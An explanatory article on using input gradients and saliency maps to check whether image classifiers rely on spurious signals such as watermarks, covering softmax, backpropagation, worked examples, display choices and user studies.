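# Input gradients as a check on what image classifiers have learned

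## What is an image classifier expected to learn, and why is accuracy not enough to tell?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog" or "fracture" and "no fracture". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values that a computer tunes on labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rule a network uses to separate cats from dogs, so the people who deploy it cannot look up whether it responds to the animal or to something that happened to appear with the animal in the examples. One check uses calculus to compute, for every pixel, how strongly a small change in that pixel would affect the model's output. A program draws the results as a picture, and a person looks at where the large values fall.

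### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, an image is an array of numbers. A colour photograph has a height, a width and three channels, one each for red, green and blue. *Image representation*, a chapter of an online MIT textbook, gives the example of a 12-megapixel phone photo, which has about 4,000 by 3,000 pixels with three values each, or some 36 million numbers. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Classifiers often work on much smaller images. The teaching example in Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers across the three channels.

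A classifier is a function from this array to a short list of numbers, one per class. Each number is a *class score*, or logit, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. The simplest classifiers multiply every pixel value by a weight, add up the products and add a constant. The Stanford slides give an example with an image of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog weights give 437.9, so the model answers "dog", whatever the four pixels depict. A neural network chains many such steps with simple nonlinear operations in between, but its input and output have the same form.

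Scores can be negative or very large, so a function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total:

probability of class j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score of k) over all classes k

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* gives an example in which a picture scores 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, keeping their order. Adding the same amount to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

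Training requires a large set of images with correct labels. For each image, the computer calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss for the picture above is about 0.37 if the correct label is chicken and 2.30 if it is dog. The computer then adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the average loss. This procedure doesn't specify what a chicken is or which pixels the model should rely on, so using any image content that helps predict the label will lower the loss.

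After training a classifier, developers measure its accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on a *test set* of images it was not trained on. They usually make the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random.

### Equal accuracy, different models

Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive demonstration from December 2022, compares two classifiers for cats and dogs. Their predictions hardly differ on a test set of 50 images, so a developer would have no good reason to prefer one. On a different collection of images, one model labels almost every image "dog". In the first test set, every cat photograph has a small watermark in the corner and no dog photograph does. The failing model was trained on images with the same flaw and learned to treat the watermark as the sign of a cat, while the other model was trained on images without watermarks.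 On a test set without watermarks and with equal numbers of cats and dogs, a model that always predicts "dog" is right half the time, which is no better than chance.

The *expected association* is the link between image content and label that people intend a model to learn. In a cat-and-dog classifier, the label should depend on the animal. The watermark is a *spurious signal*, image content that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

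The first test set did not reveal the problem because it had the same regularities as the training images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simpler example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, since the network could use shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three rules also pass a test set from the same source. The network had learned to use position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance dropped to random guessing. More testing on the original kind of image would not have exposed this. Such regularities can also occur without a careless watermark. Cows mostly stand on grass, so even a very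 large collection of cow photographs will mostly show them on grass.

When several rules are equally accurate, which one training produces is more or less an accident, so it may not be the intended one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. The models reached equivalent accuracy on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, which are evaluations that probe one particular behaviour. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records.

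Sometimes the wrong model has the higher accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues recount the case of a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous, and they may have based that judgement on information that the photograph lacks. The ink is therefore real evidence about the label, and a model that doesn't use it will tend to score lower on a test set full of inked lesions. But in a clinic the classifier is supposed to help with the diagnosis, before any ink has been drawn.

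Newer and larger models have not made the problem go away. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models, networks that classify a picture by how closely it matches a short text about each class. One of their tests, UrbanCars, uses composite pictures. Each shows a city-type or country-type car on a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. That makes eight combinations, and the researchers recorded each model's accuracy on its worst one. Three of the models lie within two percentage points of each other on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 classes:

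| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on worst UrbanCars group |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 (ViT-gopt-16) | 85.0% | 73.6% |
| SigLIP (ViT-SO400M-14) | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| ViT-bigG-14-worldwide | 83.0% | 31.2% |

With two possible answers, 31.2% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which is consistent with a model that follows the surroundings instead of the car. A general bias towards one type of car would also lower accuracy on some groups, so the result is not proof. Across all the models, size was almost unrelated to worst-group accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation). Training data mattered more, as models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on their worst group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size.

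All of these failures were discovered because somebody had a second test set that could reveal them. Building one requires a suspicion about what might be wrong and images in which the suspect content no longer goes with the label, and many developers have neither.

### Who decides what is spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is a coincidence or if a third factor produces it. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, starts from this definition. The definition is of limited help in judging a classifier, because a spurious correlation can still be useful for prediction. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) point out that the range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since both depend on the phase of the moon, but someone could predict the tidal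 range fairly well from the brightness.

Bell and Wang examined how 287 machine-learning papers use the word "spurious", and only 12 defined it in terms of causation. The papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to hold on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), may do harm (80) or is something a human would not use (53), and some papers gave more than one of these reasons. Relying on a watermark is a fault by almost any of these standards, but other cases depend on which standard is used. Fur texture, for example, is relevant to identifying an animal, but Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects largely by shape. They also note that imitating people is not always the aim. In medicine, developers may want a system that does better than a doctor, perhaps by using something doctors overlook.

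It is harder to decide whether a classifier should use context. ImageNet has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish, and Bell and Wang discuss one of its pictures, in which a person holds up a catch. The label list contains "tench" but neither "angler" nor "person", so by the benchmark's rules only the fish should count. For someone sorting holiday photographs, the person would matter too. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for reliance on backgrounds, accepts that humans also use context, and treats it as a problem only when context alone is enough to produce the label for an object that isn't in the picture. By that standard, a classifier may reasonably treat grass as evidence for "cow", but it should not label an empty meadow "cow".

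The expectation of what a classifier should learn comes from whoever defines the task and from people who know the subject well enough to say what is relevant to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) state in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that calling a signal spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. In their example, a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. Anyone can see that a watermark is not part of a cat, but a layperson may not know whether a bright patch on an X-ray is anatomy, an implant or a technician's marker, and so cannot say whether the model should rely on it.

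### From the model's output to a map

Experiments can establish what a particular model's output depends on, whatever anybody expected it to learn. Adebayo and colleagues take images that lack a given signal and that the model does not assign to the suspect class. They paste the signal into each image and call the proportion that switch to that class the spurious score. They treat a model as relying on the signal if the score is above 0.85, and as normal if the score stays below 0.1 for every signal and class they test. This measures reliance directly, but only for a signal that one already has in mind. Google PAIR's demonstration includes a cruder experiment that needs no such guess. It covers one patch of the image after another with a black box and tracks the prediction. This requires running the model again for every patch, and it misses effects that appear only when several patches are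 covered together.

Derivatives give an answer for every pixel at once. The *partial derivative* of a function with respect to one of its inputs is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Dive into Deep Learning's *Calculus* has an example with two inputs, here called a and b:

f(a, b) = (a − 1)² + (a + b − 1)² + (a + 2b)²

At a = 1 and b = 0, the function f equals 1. Raising a to 1.01 while b stays at 0 increases f to 1.0203, a change of about twice the step. Raising b to 0.01 while a stays at 1 increases f to 1.0405, a change of about four times the step. As the steps shrink, these ratios approach 2 and 4. These limits are the partial derivatives of f at that point, and the list of them, (2, 4), is the *gradient*. The gradient describes only small steps. Raising a by a whole unit increases f by 5, whereas the derivative alone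 would give an increase of 2.

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. To examine a trained classifier, one keeps the weights fixed and differentiates an output, such as the cat score, with respect to the pixel values. The result is the *input gradient*, which has one entry for every number in the image, or 3,072 for the small picture in the Stanford slides. Computing it is one of the simplest methods of *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. An input gradient drawn as a picture, with one brightness or colour per pixel, is a *gradient map*. Gradient maps are a type of *saliency map*, a picture that marks which parts of an image mattered to a model's output.

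The features a map highlights can differ both from those the label should depend on and from those the output does depend on. Google PAIR presents a model that relies on the animal's colour. Its maps mostly highlight the face and body, where a viewer would want them to. A viewer who compares such a map with the expected association therefore finds nothing wrong, although nobody meant the model to learn colour.

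The proposed check is to compute the input gradient of a trained classifier's class score for an image, show it as a map beside the image, and ask a person whether the bright pixels lie where they should, such as on the cat rather than in the corner. This requires no clean test set and no prior guess about what might have gone wrong, and people have already used a related kind of map to show that a classifier was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. But unlike accuracy testing, the check works only if large gradients fall on the content that actually drives the output and the person looking knows what that content should be.

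## What does a partial derivative say about a pixel's influence?

In a classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values, a pixel's partial derivative is its weight. The fourth pixel in the four-pixel example had a weight of 2.0 for the cat score, so raising that pixel by one unit raises the score by 2.0, regardless of how bright it already is or what values the other pixels have.

A pixel's contribution to the score, measured against an image in which that pixel is zero, is its weight times its value. The fourth pixel has by far the largest weight, but its value was only 2, so it added 4.0 to the score. The second pixel had a weight of −0.5 and a value of 231, so it subtracted 115.5. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) distinguishes an input's contribution from the derivative, which measures how sensitive the output is to that input. An input gradient lists these sensitivities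 for all the pixels.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, object that a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so the gradient cannot show what matters in a particular one. Suppose a linear classifier has learned to treat a corner watermark as the sign of a cat. Its weights are large in the corner, so its gradient map is bright there for every photograph, including photographs of dogs with no watermark. The bright corner shows that the model would respond to a change there, which is enough to make a viewer suspect a watermark, but the viewer would be wrong to conclude that the model found something in the corner of a dog photograph.

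### A straight-line approximation near one image

The score of a neural network is not a weighted sum of pixels, so it has no fixed list of weights to inspect. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended the idea with a first-order Taylor expansion, the standard way of approximating a curved function by a straight one near a chosen point:

score of changed image ≈ score of original image + sum over all pixels of (derivative × change in pixel value)

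The derivatives take the place of the weights, but each image has its own set. Simonyan and colleagues applied this to a network with 1,000 classes, trained on 1.2 million photographs. They also interpreted a large derivative as a sign that a small change to that pixel would change the class score a lot.

They then said that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. The Taylor expansion doesn't support this, because it holds for any differentiable score, including the score of a network that responds to watermarks. Somebody looking at the map is trying to find out whether the sensitive pixels lie on the object.

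### An earlier definition, with probabilities

Researchers differentiated network outputs with respect to inputs long before anyone did it for photographs. *NeuralSens* (2020), which describes a software package for this kind of analysis, cites work from the mid-1990s. Researchers usually computed the derivatives over a whole data set, for example to decide whether an input variable was irrelevant and could be removed.

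*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defines the explanation of an individual decision by a two-class model as the gradient of the positive class's probability at that input. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the absolute value shows by how much. Together, the entries give the direction in which the probability rises most steeply. For more than two classes, the paper uses the gradient of the probability that the label is *not* the predicted one, so a positive entry marks a feature whose increase would make the predicted label less likely.

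The first example from Baehrens and colleagues has two features, the horizontal and vertical position of a point, and one class occupies a right-angled triangle. Both features are equally important over the whole data set, but their importance can differ near a particular point. Along each of the two shorter edges, the gradient depends almost entirely on one feature, because only a step across the edge changes the class. On the long edge and at the corners, both features matter. They also fitted a model that could draw only a straight boundary, which doesn't suit a triangle, and its gradients reflected that unsuitable boundary. This is useful for checking a classifier, because the gradient should describe the rule the model has learned even if the rule is wrong.

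Another example uses measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. The task was to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species. The classifier compared each flower with its four nearest neighbours in the training data, and made 3 mistakes on 100 training flowers and 4 on 50 test flowers. Its output jumps between two labels, so it has no useful gradient. Baehrens and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth probability model to imitate the classifier's labels, with 3% disagreement, and took that model's gradient.

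The combination of petal length and petal width, roughly the area of the petal, mattered most. But *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones, so the gradients for *setosa* and *virginica* pointed in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients over all the flowers could have cancelled out much of this effect.

Baehrens and colleagues found a similar local exception in a set of 6,512 chemical compounds. Their model used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations. One of these substructures, the epoxide, had a positive derivative in almost all the non-steroids that contained it, so adding more of it would have raised the predicted probability. In almost all the steroids that contained it, the derivative was just below zero. Chemists already knew that epoxides don't have this mutagenic effect in steroids,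 but that knowledge was not an input to the model.

### From the score back to the pixels

A program could estimate the score's derivatives by slightly changing one image value at a time, rerunning the network and measuring how much the score changes. For an image of 3,072 numbers, this would take 3,073 runs, including one on the unchanged image. *Backpropagation*, the algorithm that also computes the gradients for training, gets all the derivatives from one forward pass and one backward pass.

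Backpropagation computes the partial derivatives using the chain rule. If a pixel affects an intermediate value and that value affects the score, the program multiplies the two rates of change. If the pixel affects the score by several routes, the program adds the results for the routes. It first runs the network on the image and stores the intermediate values. It then starts at the class score, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. At each layer, it uses the score's derivatives with respect to the layer's outputs to compute the derivatives with respect to its inputs.

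Simonyan and colleagues give the backward rules for three common kinds of layer. A *convolutional layer* slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. If a grid with the weights 1, 2 and 5 moves right along a single row of pixels, a given pixel falls under the 5, then the 2, then the 1, so it contributes to three sums. If the score's derivatives with respect to those sums are 0.1, 0 and 0.3, its derivative with respect to the pixel is 5 × 0.1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.8. The backward step is therefore also a convolution, but with the grid flipped.

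A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. During backpropagation, it passes the derivative back unchanged if its input was positive and replaces it with zero if its input was negative.

A *max-pooling layer* keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Slightly changing a smaller value doesn't affect the output, so the largest value receives the whole derivative and its neighbours receive none. Which value is largest depends on the image.

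In a network built from these layers, the gradient differs from one image to the next because the gates and switches depend on the image, while the convolution weights stay the same. A pixel's derivative can be exactly zero when every route from the pixel to the score passes through a closed gate or an unselected position.

Backpropagation requires access to the network's weights and intermediate values. Covering patches of the image and watching how the prediction changes requires only the outputs, so outsiders can test a private model this way.

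### A network with three pixels

An invented score for an image of three pixels is small enough to work through by hand:

S = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5·x3

The first two pixels raise the score only if their sum is more than 1, and the third always lowers it. For the image (0.8, 0.6, 0.4), the ReLU's input is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. Its output is also 0.4, so S = 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

The derivative of S with respect to the ReLU's output is 2. The ReLU's input is 0.4, which is positive, so the derivative with respect to that input is also 2. Both x1 and x2 enter the sum with a weight of 1, so each has a derivative of 2. The third pixel affects the score directly, with a derivative of −0.5. The input gradient is therefore (2, 2, −0.5).

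Raising x1 by 0.05 should therefore raise the score by about 0.1. When x1 is 0.85, the ReLU outputs 0.45 and S = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, an increase of exactly 0.1.

For the image (0.4, 0.5, 0.4), the ReLU receives −0.1 and returns zero. The score is −0.2 and the gradient is (0, 0, −0.5). The formula is the same, but the derivatives for the first two pixels, which were the largest before, are now zero.

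The prediction for x1 was exact because a network made of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explain in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) that the whole network is a linear model with a constant gradient as long as no gate opens or closes. Images with the same gates open form a region with flat sides. The three-pixel example has one boundary between regions, at x1 + x2 = 1.

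Lee and colleagues also show how to calculate the distance to the nearest boundary. They divide the absolute value of each ReLU's input by the length of that input's gradient, and take the smallest result. Here the gradient of x1 + x2 − 1 is (1, 1, 0), whose length is √2. The first image is 0.4 ÷ √2, or about 0.28, from the boundary, and the second is 0.1 ÷ √2, or about 0.07. Any change to the image smaller than this distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, leaves the gradient unchanged.

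A real classifier has many ReLUs, and the gradient is only sure to hold until a change in the input reaches the nearest boundary, where one of them switches on or off. Lee and colleagues report that the derivatives of deep networks are unstable in general, and they propose a training method that enlarges the regions where the derivatives are stable. In an ordinary network, the gradient may no longer apply after a visible change to the image.

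### Score or probability

Each class score has its own gradient at a given image. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) includes 40 pictures of gradients at one image, one for each of the ten output nodes of four digit classifiers. Anyone who computes an input gradient has to choose an output and whether to differentiate its score, as Simonyan and colleagues did, or its probability, as Baehrens and colleagues did.

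Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the two are related. With two classes, if p is the probability of the first, then

gradient of p = p(1 − p) × (gradient of the first score − gradient of the second score)

Some two-class models fix one score at zero, so the bracket is the gradient of the other score. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If S in the three-pixel example is the score in such a model, the first image has p ≈ 0.65 and a factor of about 0.23, so the probability gradient is about (0.46, 0.46, −0.11). The pixels' derivatives stay in the same proportion to each other, but they all shrink as the model becomes more confident. Comparing raw probability gradients between images would therefore make a confident decision look less sensitive to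 its pixels than an uncertain one, even if the score gradients were identical.

With three or more classes, the pattern can change as well. In the earlier softmax example, the probabilities were 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. Suppose a pixel has a derivative of 1 for the chicken score, 3 for the cat score and 0 for the dog score. Brightening it raises the chicken score but lowers the chicken probability, because the cat score rises faster. The derivative of the chicken probability is 0.69 × (1 − 0.69 × 1 − 0.21 × 3), or about −0.22. The pixel would therefore have opposite signs in maps of the chicken score and the chicken probability.

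Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores to probabilities. They explained why when discussing a related technique, in which a program generates an image that maximises the output for a class. The program can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the other classes' scores, and they wanted the image to show the class itself. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, because the model's decision depends on how the scores compare and a single score ignores the other classes. They also argue that adding the same function of the image to every score changes the score gradients but not the probabilities. They make an exception for methods whose gradients tend to vanish when the model is nearly certain. The plain input gradient has this problem when applied to probabilities, because it uses only the derivative at the image itself. Using the score avoids this problem, but the resulting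 map shows what would raise the cat score, which is not necessarily what separates cats from dogs.

### Large changes, joint changes and missing objects

The three-pixel score shows how far off the Taylor expansion can be for larger steps:

| Starting image | Change | Change in S predicted from the gradient | Actual change in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) | x1 set to 0 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) | x2 set to 0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
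| (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) | x1 and x2 set to 0 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.4) | x1 raised by 0.4 | 0 | +0.6 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.4) | x1 raised by 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.4) | x2 raised by 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.4) | x1 and x2 both raised by 0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |

In the first image, setting either pixel to zero closes the gate, so setting the other to zero as well has no further effect. In the second image, a step of 0.1 in either pixel alone doesn't open the gate, but a step of 0.1 in both does. The gradient is a reliable guide to joint changes within one linear region, where the effects of separate changes add up, but not across a boundary. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, point out that a feature can change the prediction substantially and still have a derivative near zero where the function is locally flat, which is called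 saturation.

Baehrens and colleagues tried larger steps on real images. They trained a classifier to tell handwritten twos from eights in 16-by-16-pixel images, and again took the gradient of a smooth approximation of the classifier. Starting from a digit, they moved in equal steps along the gradient computed for the original image, without recomputing it. Some twos gained the strokes they lacked and turned into eights. Other digits never reached the opposite class. For the eights, this was probably because some of them lay deep among other eights.

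Testing whether a classifier needs the cat is a different operation, because it means replacing every pixel of the cat with something, and the result may depend on the replacement. Fong and Vedaldi consider a constant colour, random noise and a blur. They argue that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on how one varies the input, and that deleting regions is a more natural way to find the ones a classifier uses than moving each pixel slightly in an arbitrary direction. That seems right if the question is what the decision depends on. But a photograph with a grey patch in the middle is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may have little to do with the cat's absence.

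*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial, illustrates the distinction with a network that detects cars. The gradient shows "what makes this image more/less a car" but not what makes it a car in the first place. A pixel on the car's door may have a small derivative because slightly more or less red there makes no difference, even though the network would not recognise the car without the door.

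Sarpong and Commey warn against treating attributions as causal effects without assumptions about how the data arose. An input gradient does, however, describe the effect of one kind of intervention, changing one number in the array and leaving the others alone. No change in the photographed scene works like that. If the cat turns its head or a cloud covers the sun, thousands of pixels change at once, many of them by large amounts.

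## How is a gradient turned into a picture that a person can read?

The input gradient for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, three for each pixel. Some are positive and some negative, and most are close to zero. A program drawing the gradient must turn each pixel's three numbers into one brightness or colour, and two programs can make very different pictures from the same gradient.

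### One class and one number per pixel

The program needs a class before it can compute anything. Simonyan and colleagues used the class with the highest score. For photographs that contain two classes, such as a cat and a dog, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (*SmoothGrad*, 2017) scaled each class's map to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other and coloured the result from blue through grey to red. The scaling can reverse which class's score a pixel appears to raise more. Suppose a pixel has a derivative of 3 for the cat score and 1 for the dog score, and the cat map runs from 0 to 6 and the dog map from 0 to 1. The scaled values are 0.5 and 1, so the pixel gets the dog's colour, although brightening it would raise the cat score more.

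Next, the program combines the derivatives for red, green and blue. Julia-XAI, a set of software packages for explaining models, offers four ways to do this. They give different results for a pixel with the derivatives (0.2, −0.9, 0.4), and they disagree about how it compares with a pixel whose derivatives are all 0.5:

| Method | (0.2, −0.9, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Small change that the number describes |
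|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum magnitude | 0.9 | 0.5 | Changing only the most influential channel |
| Sum | −0.3 | 1.5 | Raising all three channels equally |
| Sum of magnitudes | 1.5 | 1.5 | Changing every channel equally, each in the direction that raises the score |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 1.00 | 0.87 | Changing the colour in the direction that raises the score fastest |

The first pixel is brighter than the second under maximum magnitude, but the two are equally bright under the sum of magnitudes. The plain sum gives them opposite signs. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) also tried the largest signed value in their study of classifiers of damaged barley grains, *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*. For the first pixel, that value is 0.4, which hides that its strongest derivative is negative.

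### Positive and negative values

The sign of a derivative can depend on whether the object is lighter or darker than its background, so a negative derivative doesn't mean that the pixel is evidence against the class. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a dark ball on a bright background would have negative derivatives, and a white ball on a dark background would have positive ones. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. The sign is more useful for handwritten digits that are always white on black, because a positive derivative does indicate support for the class there.

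*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compares signed and absolute values on networks with a planted shortcut. The researchers added a pattern to some training images and changed their labels, so the network learned to give the new label whenever the pattern was present. They then selected the highest-valued pixels in each map, matching the number of pixels in the pattern, and counted how many lay inside it. For input gradients, absolute values did better than signed ones on all three image collections. Ranking by signed value puts pixels with large negative derivatives last, even though the output is very sensitive to them. Gradients of the score also located the pattern better than gradients of the probability.

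Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, object that absolute values merge pixels with opposite effects, and they recommend separate colours for positive and negative values. Their maps show integrated gradients, which combine gradients from a series of images between a black image and the photograph. The sign of an integrated gradient shows whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, so dropping the sign loses more information than it would with plain gradients.

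Google PAIR instead squares the derivatives, which also removes the sign and makes a value three times as large as another appear nine times as bright. *LibraGrad* (2024), which proposes an attribution method for a different type of network, replaces negative values with zero before drawing. Doing this to an input gradient could remove the dark ball from the map.

### Scaling each map separately

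Derivatives don't correspond to any particular brightness, so the program has to rescale them, usually separately for each map. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, takes absolute values and rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. The pixel with the largest value in each map therefore gets the same brightness, whether its derivative was 0.002 or 20.

*Visual-TCAV* (2024) measures how much scaling each map separately can mislead, though its maps show where a network detects a chosen concept and are not gradient maps. The concept was a tag that the researchers had added to some of the images, so the map should be dark on images without the tag. When the researchers scaled each map separately, its average brightness on those images was 0.44 for one kind of tag and 0.27 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the same bounds for all images, as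 they preferred, it was below 0.003.

Tětková and colleagues also recommend using one scale for a whole set of maps, so that brightness can be compared between images. But probability gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident, so a shared scale would make the most confident decisions look as if no pixel mattered.

Stretching a signed map also moves zero. If the values run from −1 to 3, zero ends up a quarter of the way along the colour scale, so a viewer can't easily tell which pixels have no influence. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, avoids this by giving signed values a two-sided palette centred on zero, and it uses a one-directional palette for values that are never negative.

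### Clipping the extremes

A few pixels often have far larger derivatives than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues warn that this can make the map almost entirely black, so they cap the values at the 99th percentile, which gives the top 1% of pixels full brightness.

In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured what a viewer misses without such a cap. They computed integrated gradients for a photograph of a fireboat and scaled them linearly. The picture looked much like one showing only the 500 strongest pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution. Covering 75% of the positive attribution required including pixels with 1/25 the attribution of the strongest one. Linear scaling gives such a pixel a brightness of about 10 out of 255, which looks black. Capping at the 99th percentile raised it to about 50, which is visible.

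The cap can hide how much more sensitive the model is to a watermark than to the rest of the image. In a 224-by-224 image, the top 1% is about 500 pixels, and a watermark of 22 by 22 pixels has 484. If every derivative in the watermark is ten times as large as the largest one on the cat, the 99th percentile falls among the cat's strongest pixels, and the program draws those pixels as bright as the watermark. A viewer would conclude that the model is about equally sensitive to both. Without the cap, the cat would be so dim that the viewer might not notice that it matters.

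### Combining the map with the photograph

Some programs multiply the derivatives by the pixel values before drawing them. Smilkov and colleagues note that this gives sharper pictures, but that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. If black has the value 0, a black ball can never appear in the map, however sensitive the score is to it.

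A viewer also has to match the bright pixels to the image content. This is hard when the map and the photograph are side by side, but laying the map on top hides part of the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues either overlay the map on a grey version of the photograph, so that the colours don't clash, or draw only outlines. To draw the outlines, they fill small holes in the map, remove stray specks, group the remaining pixels that touch, and draw a border around the groups with the most attribution. They acknowledge that a model may rely on a texture that looks like noise, in which case removing the specks also removes pixels that the model used.

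Five ophthalmologists compared displays of the same integrated gradients for a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Two of the five assessed each image and chose the display that better supported their own evaluation. On 87 images, they preferred the plain linear display to a clipped one by about two to one. The clipped display, which capped values at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero, more often highlighted features the doctors considered irrelevant. The linear display more often missed important ones. On another 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines to the clipped display, again by about two to one. These preferences are a poor guide to choosing a display for checking a classifier, because a feature that a doctor considers irrelevant may be one the model is wrongly using.

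### Finding the object from the map

Simonyan and colleagues took the largest gradient magnitude across the three colour channels at each pixel. They averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image. To test whether the maps could locate objects, they entered them in the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Entrants could make five guesses per image, each with a label and a box around the object. The top-5 error is the share of images for which no guess was right.

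To turn a map into a box, they treated pixels above the map's 95th percentile as samples of the object's colours and pixels below the 30th as samples of the background's. A standard segmentation program then used these colours to divide the image into foreground and background. They drew a box around the largest connected piece of foreground, and did this for each of the network's five most likely classes.

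The top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The network had trained only on image labels, but it still did better than the same group's entry from the year before, which had trained on object locations and had an error of 50.0%. Some of the 46.4% probably came from misclassified images, since the network's five most likely classes didn't include the correct one for 17.7% of images in a separate validation set.

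The gradients therefore contain information about where objects are. It is harder to say how much, because the segmentation program also helped locate them. Simonyan and colleagues added the program because a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, and colour can be used to find the rest. They didn't report how well the program would do if it started instead from the centre of the image, where photographers often place their subject.

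The result is weaker evidence of which features the model used. A box around a cat is equally correct whether the network responds to the cat's ears or the colour of its fur. The contest also counts every misplaced box as a failure of the method, so if a network relied on a watermark, an accurate map would lead to a box around the watermark, which would be scored as an error.

### How the display changes people's judgement

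Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested whether the way a map is drawn affects people's judgement of where it points. They recruited 90 people (49 through an online platform and 41 college students) and assigned 30 to each of three displays. The heatmap gave every pixel a colour, the contour plot drew lines of equal value, and the binary mask showed only the pixels above a threshold.

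Each person completed 60 trials. Each trial showed one image and one map, drawn with nine different settings, such as nine thresholds for the mask. The person selected every version that faithfully captured the object, giving a count from 0 to 9. The researchers chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly. A third covered the object and much else, a third covered only part of the object, and a third partly overlapped it.

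Fit was measured as the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. The type of display had no significant effect on its own, but it changed how strongly people responded to a better fit. For each increase of 0.1 in fit, people selected about 0.85 more versions with contours and 0.80 more with heatmaps, but only 0.44 more with masks. People could disregard a faint region in a heatmap, whereas a mask shows faint and strong regions alike.

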